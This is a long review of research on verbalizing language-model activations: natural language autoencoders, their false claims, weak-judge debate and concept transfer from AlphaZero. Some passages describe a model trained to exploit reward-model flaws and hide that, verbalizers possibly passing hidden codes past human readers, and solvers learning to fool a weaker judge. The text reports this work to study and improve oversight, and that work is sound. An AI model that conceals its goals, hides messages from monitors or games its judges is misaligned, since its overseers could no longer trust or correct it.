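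*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can use the activation to work out roughly what text the target model was reading, then answer as anyone who had read that text would. It would score well without detecting anything about the target model's own thinking. Hiding the text from the oracle doesn't fully prevent this, because the activation contains so much information about the text. The same concern applies to NLAs.

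Sparse autoencoders, an older method, break an activation down into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder itself produces no text; a person or another model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The arithmetic is simple, which leaves less room for fabrication, but the dictionary is fixed, so the method misses any concept without an entry.

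A well-labelled feature may also matter less than it seems to. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to particular names. Removing 15 of them at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts in a task about those names. This was a small experiment on an old language model, but it shows why researchers who find a description that matches an activation also have to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes.

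### Editing an explanation to change what the model does

NLAs make such experiments easy to set up because a person can edit an NLA's explanation and use the reconstructor to turn the edited text into numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

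The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the target model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But the method worked only about half the time, and it produced some odd lines, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

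The experiment is good evidence that the activation contained something about the coming rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because a push towards "mouse" might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received a hidden instruction showing that even numbers earn a reward, and then a request for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the explanations to mention a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. The edit named no number, so it seems to have changed something that the model's choice depended on. However, the behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

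Both experiments test only the words the researchers edited. The explanation of the rabbit couplet also contained the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt.

The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the points in an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. In the draft paper *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) reached the same conclusion about one of the NLAs that Anthropic released. So the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry the information, although the explanations can still be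 false.

Explanations also became more informative during training, as measured by five tests of whether a reader could use them to recover facts about the text or predict the model's behaviour. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one test. A language model could probably do well on all five tests by reading the original text, so they are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are necessary.

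### An audit with a known answer

A harder test is whether an NLA can help someone discover a fact that the target model conceals. Anthropic had earlier built such a model from Claude Haiku 3.5. It first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 flaws that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide this.

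An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It won if it established that the target was aware that its habits exploited known flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

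In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the reply included chocolate, and ran the NLA on that reply. Some of the explanations described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits.

Because the researchers planted the motive themselves, this is a cleaner test than Anthropic's NLA-assisted audits of released models. The success was still modest. The agent failed at least 85% of the time, and the output of an NLA that read a later layer never mentioned reward models. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training found the fictional study almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no further advantage.

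The verbalizer's words may also have come from its own parameters, which already contained the fictional study because it started as a copy of the target. An activation might have triggered that knowledge without encoding it. An auditor would still learn the secret, but someone who wanted to know what the target's activations encoded at that moment could be misled.

### How often the explanations are false

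Confabulations in NLA explanations usually get the subject right but the details wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 generated the false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals. About 64% of the same NLA's claims about general themes were accurate, compared with 28% of those about named people and things and 24% of those about finer details.

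The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to fall, because deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

The trend looks worse on smaller open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three of them and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations were absent from the source text or contradicted by it. For example, one source gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave his surname as both Ellis and Ellzell.

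Those percentages overstate the number of false claims, because Lek and colleagues count every claim the source text doesn't support. A correct report that the model was about to write "rabbit" would count against the NLA, since the word isn't in the text yet. Even so, invented surnames are false, and they appeared in explanations that were otherwise useful. A separate language model that read only the explanations could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

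A replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tested how much the warm start matters. The researchers first added the same sentence about the need to destroy Carthage to every one of Claude's summaries. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but the main training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space without improving the reconstruction.

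They then had Claude write summaries that were false but related to the text. The main training did not correct these nearly as well:

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Here, a claim is "plausible" if another Claude model judges it accurate about the source text. The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal run, most of the plausible claims disappeared while the score improved.

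### Why a good reconstruction doesn't show that the text is true

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an NLA's text can identify an activation even if it describes it wrongly. If everyone in a village calls a bald man Curly, the name still identifies him. Similarly, the reconstructor needs enough information to tell one activation from another, and a false sentence can supply it.

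Denamganaï's experiment separates the two abilities. He used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a very sympathetic human reader, ranking descriptions by how well they fitted an activation. When the rivals were descriptions of activations from other conversations, the right one ranked higher in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one claim made false, the original ranked higher only 60.2% of the time. With just 35 such comparisons, that result is statistically compatible with chance. He also had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. But the contrast is large, and it follows naturally from the loss, which doesn't require an explanation to rule anything out.

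The replication suggests one way mostly false text can score well. An NLA explanation usually ends with a paragraph about the last word the target model read, and this paragraph accounts for most of the score. Claude generally quoted that word correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

False details can also carry information if they are false in a consistent way. Suppose the verbalizer writes "James" whenever the text is about a man called Mike. The reconstructor can learn that "James" means Mike, and the pair will score well while misleading human readers. An experiment on a larger Qwen model gives some evidence for this. About 90% of the specific claims had no support in the text, yet swapping the names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the general topics lowered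 it by only 0.07. The checks for hidden codes would not catch this, because "James" stays "James" when the explanation is paraphrased or translated into French.

The replication cautions that its results may not extend far, because it used one small and fairly old model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic. The claims from the NLA for Opus 4.6 were far more accurate than those from the replication's NLA, even though the Opus NLA had a lower FVE of 0.61. This confirms that the FVE is a poor guide to accuracy. It could also mean that confabulation decreases as models grow, although nobody has compared NLAs of different sizes under the same conditions.

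These error rates are all for claims about the source text, which people can read for themselves. A translator would be worth having for its claims about the target model's reasoning, and nobody has a comparable error rate for those.

### Proposed repairs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already trust the themes of NLA explanations more than the details. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since such claims are more often true, and they try to confirm anything important by another method. These habits help an expert who has time to apply them, but they don't change the explanations themselves.

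A simple fix is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy as well. The experiment on the larger Qwen model added a reward equal to the share of names and numbers in an explanation that occur in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42% and the FVE did not fall, so good reconstruction does not require false details. But the reward only covers claims that can be checked against text people already have. A verbalizer could earn more of it by copying names from the text, without becoming more accurate about the model's reasoning.

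Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly says that it lies on the east–west line. This rules out half the possibilities, but it doesn't improve a reconstructor's single best guess, because east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. Ordinary NLA training therefore doesn't reward the explanation for including this information.

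Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the explanation is now rewarded for identifying which one. Compared with ordinary NLAs they trained on the same models, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen, from 78% to 61% on Gemma and from 81% to 73% on Apertus. The explanations stayed about as useful. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't guarantee truth either.

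Denamganaï proposes training the verbalizer on the comparison it failed, between a true description and a similar but false one. This requires knowing which description is true, and for claims about a model's reasoning, finding that out is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) recommends scoring explanations with an independent reconstructor that could not have learned the verbalizer's habits, and also proposes training the target model so that its activations are easier to decode. This training might work well for future models, but it changes the reasoning that people wanted explained, and it can't help with a model that is already finished.

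Another approach is to test predictions instead of reconstruction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt. For example, if an explanation attributes a reply in Russian to a mention of vodka, a tester can change the drink and see whether the model still replies in Russian. This measures the lowest level of success for a translator, and it doesn't require knowing the truth about the model's internal states. However, an explanation that describes the behaviour correctly can pass even if it describes the computation wrongly.

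### Content that may resist words

Even a perfectly accurate verbalizer could only report what words can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model might respond to the trigger without being able to name it. The researchers don't know how often this limit would matter.

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tries to measure how much of an activation a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works out how a tiny change to an activation would alter the chance of each possible word, now or later in the text. It averages these effects over a thousand prompts. Leaving out a scaling step, the scores for all the words in the model's vocabulary are

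scores = W J h

where h is the activation, J is the averaged effect of that layer on the last one, and W is the model's own final step from numbers to words. The result is a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point.

The researchers split each concept's representation into the part that the lens could express using 16 words, and the remainder. The expressible part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to swap its choice for another by altering one part or the other by the same amount. Altering the expressible part put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A small part of the activation therefore controls what the model reports. An NLA could reconstruct most of an activation and still miss the part that matters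 for a given question, which is another reason to be cautious about the FVE.

The other 93% may still be expressible in words. The lens measures what the model is disposed to output, one token at a time, and a trained verbalizer might describe more. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to concepts that take several tokens to write. Much of what the lens misses appears to be routine tracking of grammar, which few people would want translated.

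Some of it still shapes what the model writes. When the model had to continue a passage set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens's list. It did appear when the researchers first asked about the time of the events and then showed the same passage. So a model can use a property without being ready to name it, and asking about the property can sometimes make it ready.

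With the expressible part suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and could classify the mood of a text, but its accuracy on questions that needed several silent steps of reasoning dropped almost to zero. Anthropic reports that speaking fluently and recalling simple facts do not depend on the expressible part. This is encouraging for a translator, because people are usually more interested in a model's deliberate reasoning than in its grammar. But the researchers warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might become automatic and bypass the expressible part. A superhuman skill might bypass it too, as an experienced player's feel for a chess position seems to.

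These experiments all involve concepts that have names, such as sports, countries and tenses, but a superhuman concept would have no name. The lens can only rank existing words, so it would return the nearest ones, much as the neuralese translator did. An NLA could in principle describe a new idea in a paragraph, but its warm start trains it to describe what Claude predicts a model is thinking. Nobody has yet tested an NLA on a concept that people lack.

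### Five million tokens of explanation

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and a model computes a new activation at every token. Explaining a conversation of 10,000 tokens at a single layer would therefore produce

10,000 × 500 = 5,000,000 tokens

If a token is about three-quarters of a word, 5 million tokens is 3.75 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider about 10,000 tokens the practical limit for running an NLA on every token, and auditors often examine longer records.

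One option is to read the explanations for a random sample of tokens. A sample of 50 would take about an hour and a quarter to read, but it would have about a 60% chance of missing a thought that was present at 100 of the 10,000 tokens.

The alternative is to have a second translator summarise the first one's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using AI agents to search, group and summarise explanations, and in their audit experiment an agent did all the reading. A summary of 2,500 words would keep one word in every 1,500. The summariser has only the text, so it can't check which claims match the activations, and tidying the text can discard information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed contradictions from explanations, or shortened the explanations to two or three sentences, the FVE fell substantially.

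A sensible summariser would keep the claims that recur, since those are more often true. This would remove many invented details, but also any real thought that appeared only once. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the researchers made their edit at a single token, the bracket that closed the hidden instruction.

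## Experiments with translators stronger than their targets or judges

The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder is about as capable as its target model. The case for a stronger translator assumes that a more capable one would give better explanations. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by having large models explain small ones and small models explain large ones. Other experiments study the recipient's position by having a weaker person or model judge what a stronger model has written.

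### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

One early attempt used a translator far more capable than its target. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4, then the most capable model from the company OpenAI, explain every neuron in GPT-2, a model from 2019. A neuron is a unit that computes one of the numbers in an activation. The method had three steps:

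1. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with the neuron's value at each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's value at each token of some passages.
3. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real values. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

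OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations scored at least 0.8. Most of the neurons they explained were not very interesting, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores rose with the ability of the explaining model, which supports the assumption that a stronger translator explains better. But GPT-4 did worse than people, and the method worked less well on larger target models. OpenAI noted that a neuron might stand for several unrelated things, or for a single concept that people have no word for. Researchers cannot tell from a low score whether either is the case or the explaining model just failed to spot the pattern.

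High scores turned out to be unreliable too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took a random 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, which by their count were about 1,700, or the top 0.6%. They tested each neuron on words that fitted its explanation, and also looked for other words that activated it. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the words that the neurons responded to. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

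This could happen because the scoring method used ten passages per neuron, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake would lower the score only if "2001" appeared in one of the random passages, which is unlikely.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses these neurons as the explanations suggest. If a neuron represents years, copying its value from one prompt about a year into another should change the year the model predicts next. They found little or no effect. Models probably spread most concepts across many neurons, which is one reason later researchers turned from single neurons to features.

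GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-2, so a lack of ability was probably not the main obstacle. The units GPT-4 was explaining may have had no simple meaning, and the scoring rewarded explanations that were too broad.

### Explaining oneself and explaining a relative

A model might be able to explain its own activations better than a more capable outside model could. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) tested this idea, called privileged access, by training several models to explain the same target, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

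The researchers used features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the target and that already had short English labels. They trained each explainer to write a feature's label when given the feature in place of a word in its prompt, then tested it on 1,550 features left out of training. Another language model scored each answer against the existing label, and the researchers reported the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

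A harder test used whole activations, which contain many features at once and had not appeared in the explainers' training. These activations had no labels, so Li and colleagues used a method much like OpenAI's and scored the descriptions by how well the descriptions predicted real values, with a perfect correlation counting as 100.

The largest explainer was Llama-3.1-70B, from the same family as the target. Its activations are lists of 8,192 numbers, while the target's have 4,096, so the researchers used a matrix to convert the target's activations to the larger size. In one version, they started the matrix with random values and trained it along with the rest of the explainer. In the other, they first gave both models the same texts and adjusted the matrix until the target's converted activations were as close as possible to the larger model's own.

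| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

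Without activation alignment, the 70B model scored about 12 points lower on new features than the 8B model. Li and colleagues had used a less resource-intensive form of training for the 70B model, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the 8B model scored 76.0 when trained the same way. Aligning the activations recovered about 10 points. It gave the 70B model the same information in a more familiar form, without adding to its general ability. This suggests that a translator's success depends on how similar its representations are to the target's, as well as on how capable it is.

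Alignment helped less with whole activations. It nearly tripled the 70B model's score, but left it 16 points below the target's own score and also below the score from copying the label of the most similar known feature.

The table also raises doubts about what "privileged access" means. The predecessor and the chat version matched the target on new features and came close on whole activations, but they should have done clearly worse if the advantage came from a model's special insight into itself. When Li and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target, its chat version scored 57.1, the target itself 43.5, and Llama 34.5. A family of similar models therefore seems to share the advantage. Even the target's explanations of itself in these experiments came from a retrained copy.

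The labels were another weakness. The researchers examined 100 answers that had scored zero and blamed poor labels for 43.5% of them. They found that only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer. Two further experiments avoided this problem by asking about facts that anyone could check by running the target, which this time was Qwen3-8B.

In one experiment, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions. The explainer had to predict whether the target would change its answer without the hint, and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and a trained Llama 58.1%. An untrained Qwen was right 8.9% of the time and predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. In the other experiment, the explainer had to predict what would happen if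 part of the target's activation came from a different sentence, such as one about Rome instead of Paris. The trained Qwen was right 64.0% of the time and the trained Llama 54.1%.

This is better evidence of an advantage, but a copy of Qwen may do well with the hints without inspecting anything. It can work out its own answer to the question, and the target will usually give the same answer. That would help predict a model's behaviour, but it would not show that the copy could describe the reasoning behind an answer.

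Self-explanation also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. This could matter a lot for a new model with few reliable labels. But self-explanation still needs some correct labels, and nobody could supply them for superhuman concepts.

### One decoder for several model families

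*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system that does well even though it isn't very similar to its targets. It uses a single decoder, usually Qwen3-4B, to describe activations from models in the Llama, Gemma and Yi families. Each target has its own adapter, a small network that converts an activation into a series of artificial words for the decoder to read. In the first stage of training, the adapter learns to help the decoder reproduce the text the target was reading. In the second, the decoder also learns to answer questions such as "What was this person's profession?" about the text without seeing it.

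The researchers scored each answer by how close its meaning was to that of the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the Qwen decoder averaged 0.369, while a version of Llama trained to decode itself averaged 0.379. Across several targets, the shared decoder and the targets decoding themselves had largely similar scores. The Qwen decoder scored highest, at 0.377, on Yi-1.5-34B, a target more than eight times its size. Larger decoders were generally better at reading Llama, but not always. The average was 0.323 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.369 with 4 billion, 0.368 with 8 billion and 0.388 with 14 billion.

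These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, but the two systems did different tasks, and the universal decoder had far more help with alignment. Its adapters were more elaborate than a simple conversion and were trained on 469,000 examples before any questions came in. A plausible reading of both studies is that a model from another family starts at a disadvantage, most of which enough alignment training can remove.

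The questions were also fairly easy for a translator, because they concerned passages of at most 64 tokens that the target had just read, and any competent language model would represent much of the same information. Even so, the answers were often wrong. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* cautions against treating these answers as explanations of how the target computes.

The targets in these experiments were small or medium-sized open models reading ordinary text. None was superhuman, and most of the concepts they represented already had names. Alignment works by matching one model's representations to another's, so it might fail for a concept that only the target has. A translator copied from the target would have the concept but could still lack the words for it.

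### When the judge is weaker

A translator that reads the target well must still give an account that a less capable recipient can judge. Debate between AI systems is the best-tested way to help such a judge, but its mathematical guarantees assume ideal debaters, so experiments are needed to show how well it works with real ones.

In many experiments up to 2024, debate helped a judge answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, so some of the early success came from debaters quoting useful evidence. A translator also has access to something that the recipient can't see, but a human can't understand a list of activation values the way they can understand a quotation from a story.

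Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, known as consultancy, the stronger model argued for its solution with no critic.

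| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from having a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

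The points are on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped its judge a great deal as a critic, even though it solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and the judge solved only 12.5%. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped because it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and because the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. This explanation is promising but needs more evidence, since it rests on only five pairs.

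The critic helped mainly by giving judges something specific to check, such as an input that makes a program fail, which stopped them from approving wrong solutions. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. An AI translator could use the same arrangement with little extra computation by having one model write an explanation and another point out a claim in it that the recipient can test.

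People also seem to benefit from hearing both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. In one group, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A separate group had a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

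The improvement is encouraging, but people still chose the wrong statement about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in groups didn't help further.

The results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also set up panels of AI judges, instructing some to start with a true belief and others with a false one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and an incorrect one 27.8% of the time. This fits the worry that similar models miss the same errors, and suggests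 that a group of identical AI checkers would be a poor safeguard for a translator.

### Training against a weaker judge

Those experiments used finished models, but developers would probably train a translator on a judge's verdicts. This is riskier, because training can reward a model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied this problem by training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

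When the solver presented its work alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the solver was learning to convince the judge instead of solving the problems. Adding a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution, largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The critic's 2-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. That matters more, because in a task without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

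Without a length limit, though, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge by default unless developers add such restrictions. They acknowledge that a short critique may leave out detail the judge needs. This would be a serious drawback for a translator explaining a difficult idea.

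A related approach trains models to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In 2024, Kirchner and co-authors found that this training made solutions easier to check but less often correct than those from models trained for correctness alone. This drop in accuracy is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes reducing it by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to find correct solutions. The other, called a translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a weaker model can check, while keeping the same answer.

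This closely resembles the proposal for an AI translator, and it lets the solver think in ways that are hard to explain. Kim and Lee designed the training so that its stable outcomes are faithful and checkable translators, but this doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. The translator also starts from a written solution, which is much easier to read than an activation.

### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong

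A recipient who can't check an explanation may judge it by how convincing it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky. In four experiments with 6,923 people, participants had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In three of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a political statement before and after.

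The AI systems shifted people's ratings by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In the remaining experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to an AI gave nearly 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

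The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and counting only the accurate ones made the prediction worse. People hardly noticed false claims. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

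These conversations differ from explanations of an AI system's thinking because the AI systems were told to persuade and most of the topics were political. The effect on attitudes also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months. But training a translator to satisfy its readers could reward the same habits. An explanation with dozens of specific claims might seem better informed even if many of them were confabulations.

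A simple calculation shows how little a recipient's agreement may be worth. Suppose half of a translator's explanations are correct, and that people accept 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted explanation is correct is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

which is barely better than the 50% they started with. Now suppose they had a test that 90% of correct explanations pass but only 20% of wrong ones. An explanation that passed would have about an 82% chance of being correct. The correct explanations do equally well in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from rejecting more of the wrong ones.

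### Which variant the results favour

The evidence favours self-explanation for reading the target, as long as the model has been trained on questions with known answers. Without that training, self-explanation is a poor substitute, as Qwen's 8.9% on the hint questions shows. The explainer doesn't have to be an exact copy of the target, since closely related models did about as well.

A separate model of similar ability is a reasonable second choice for reading if it has had enough alignment training. It is better suited to being the critic, because a model with different training is less likely to share the translator's blind spots, though critics helped judges even when they were copies of the solver.

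The variant with a more capable translator has the weakest support. GPT-4 explained few of GPT-2's neurons well, and Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the much smaller model from the same family, even after alignment. Larger decoders do score higher when other things are equal, so a stronger model with better alignment might still do better. But a stronger translator would probably also be more persuasive when wrong.

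There is little direct evidence about chains of models. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and co-authors of nested oversight, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. Success fell as the supervised model grew stronger, which is a reason to keep the steps in a chain small. The study doesn't show whether an explanation would survive being passed down several steps.

Combining two of the variants therefore looks more promising than using any one alone. A trained copy of the target would write the explanation, and an unrelated model would look for claims in it that people can test. The main risk is that the copy would inherit any tendency the target has to deceive. Li and colleagues advise people to always check a model's account of itself against experiments on the model when the stakes are high.

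## Experiments on teaching people what machines have learned

An explanation can be accurate and withstand every objection from a critic, yet teach its reader nothing. One way to test whether people have understood an explanation is to see if they do better on new cases than they did before. The retina researchers did this with differences that were easy to describe. A team that included Been Kim has since tried it with ideas that are hard to describe, taken from a chess program much stronger than any person.

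### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The program then uses the network to search through possible continuations before choosing a move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that the program uses and people don't.

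They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which another player can learn and use. As in Kim's earlier method, they represent it as a direction among the network's activations, here a vector v. That method needed a person to supply examples, but this time they came from AlphaZero's search, which produces a best line of play for each position along with lines that it explored and rated lower. If an idea lies behind the best line, the activations along that line should contain more of it. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation t moves into the best line, and z⁻ₜ the activation t moves into a worse one. The method then solves

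minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. The product v · z multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which measures how much of the concept an activation contains. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the entries in v, and keeping it small removes irrelevant detail by setting most of them to zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a useful v has to score the best line strictly higher.) Schut and colleagues added further conditions by comparing the best line with worse ones that branch off a move or two later. For plans whose purpose is to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

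Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. To improve the odds of finding advanced ideas, the researchers searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, enough to win about 61% of the points in a match, so their differences reflected what AlphaZero learned late in training.

The researchers next checked whether each concept could be taught. The student had to be an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of those positions, then tested it on others. Students trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain didn't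 come merely from copying a stronger player.

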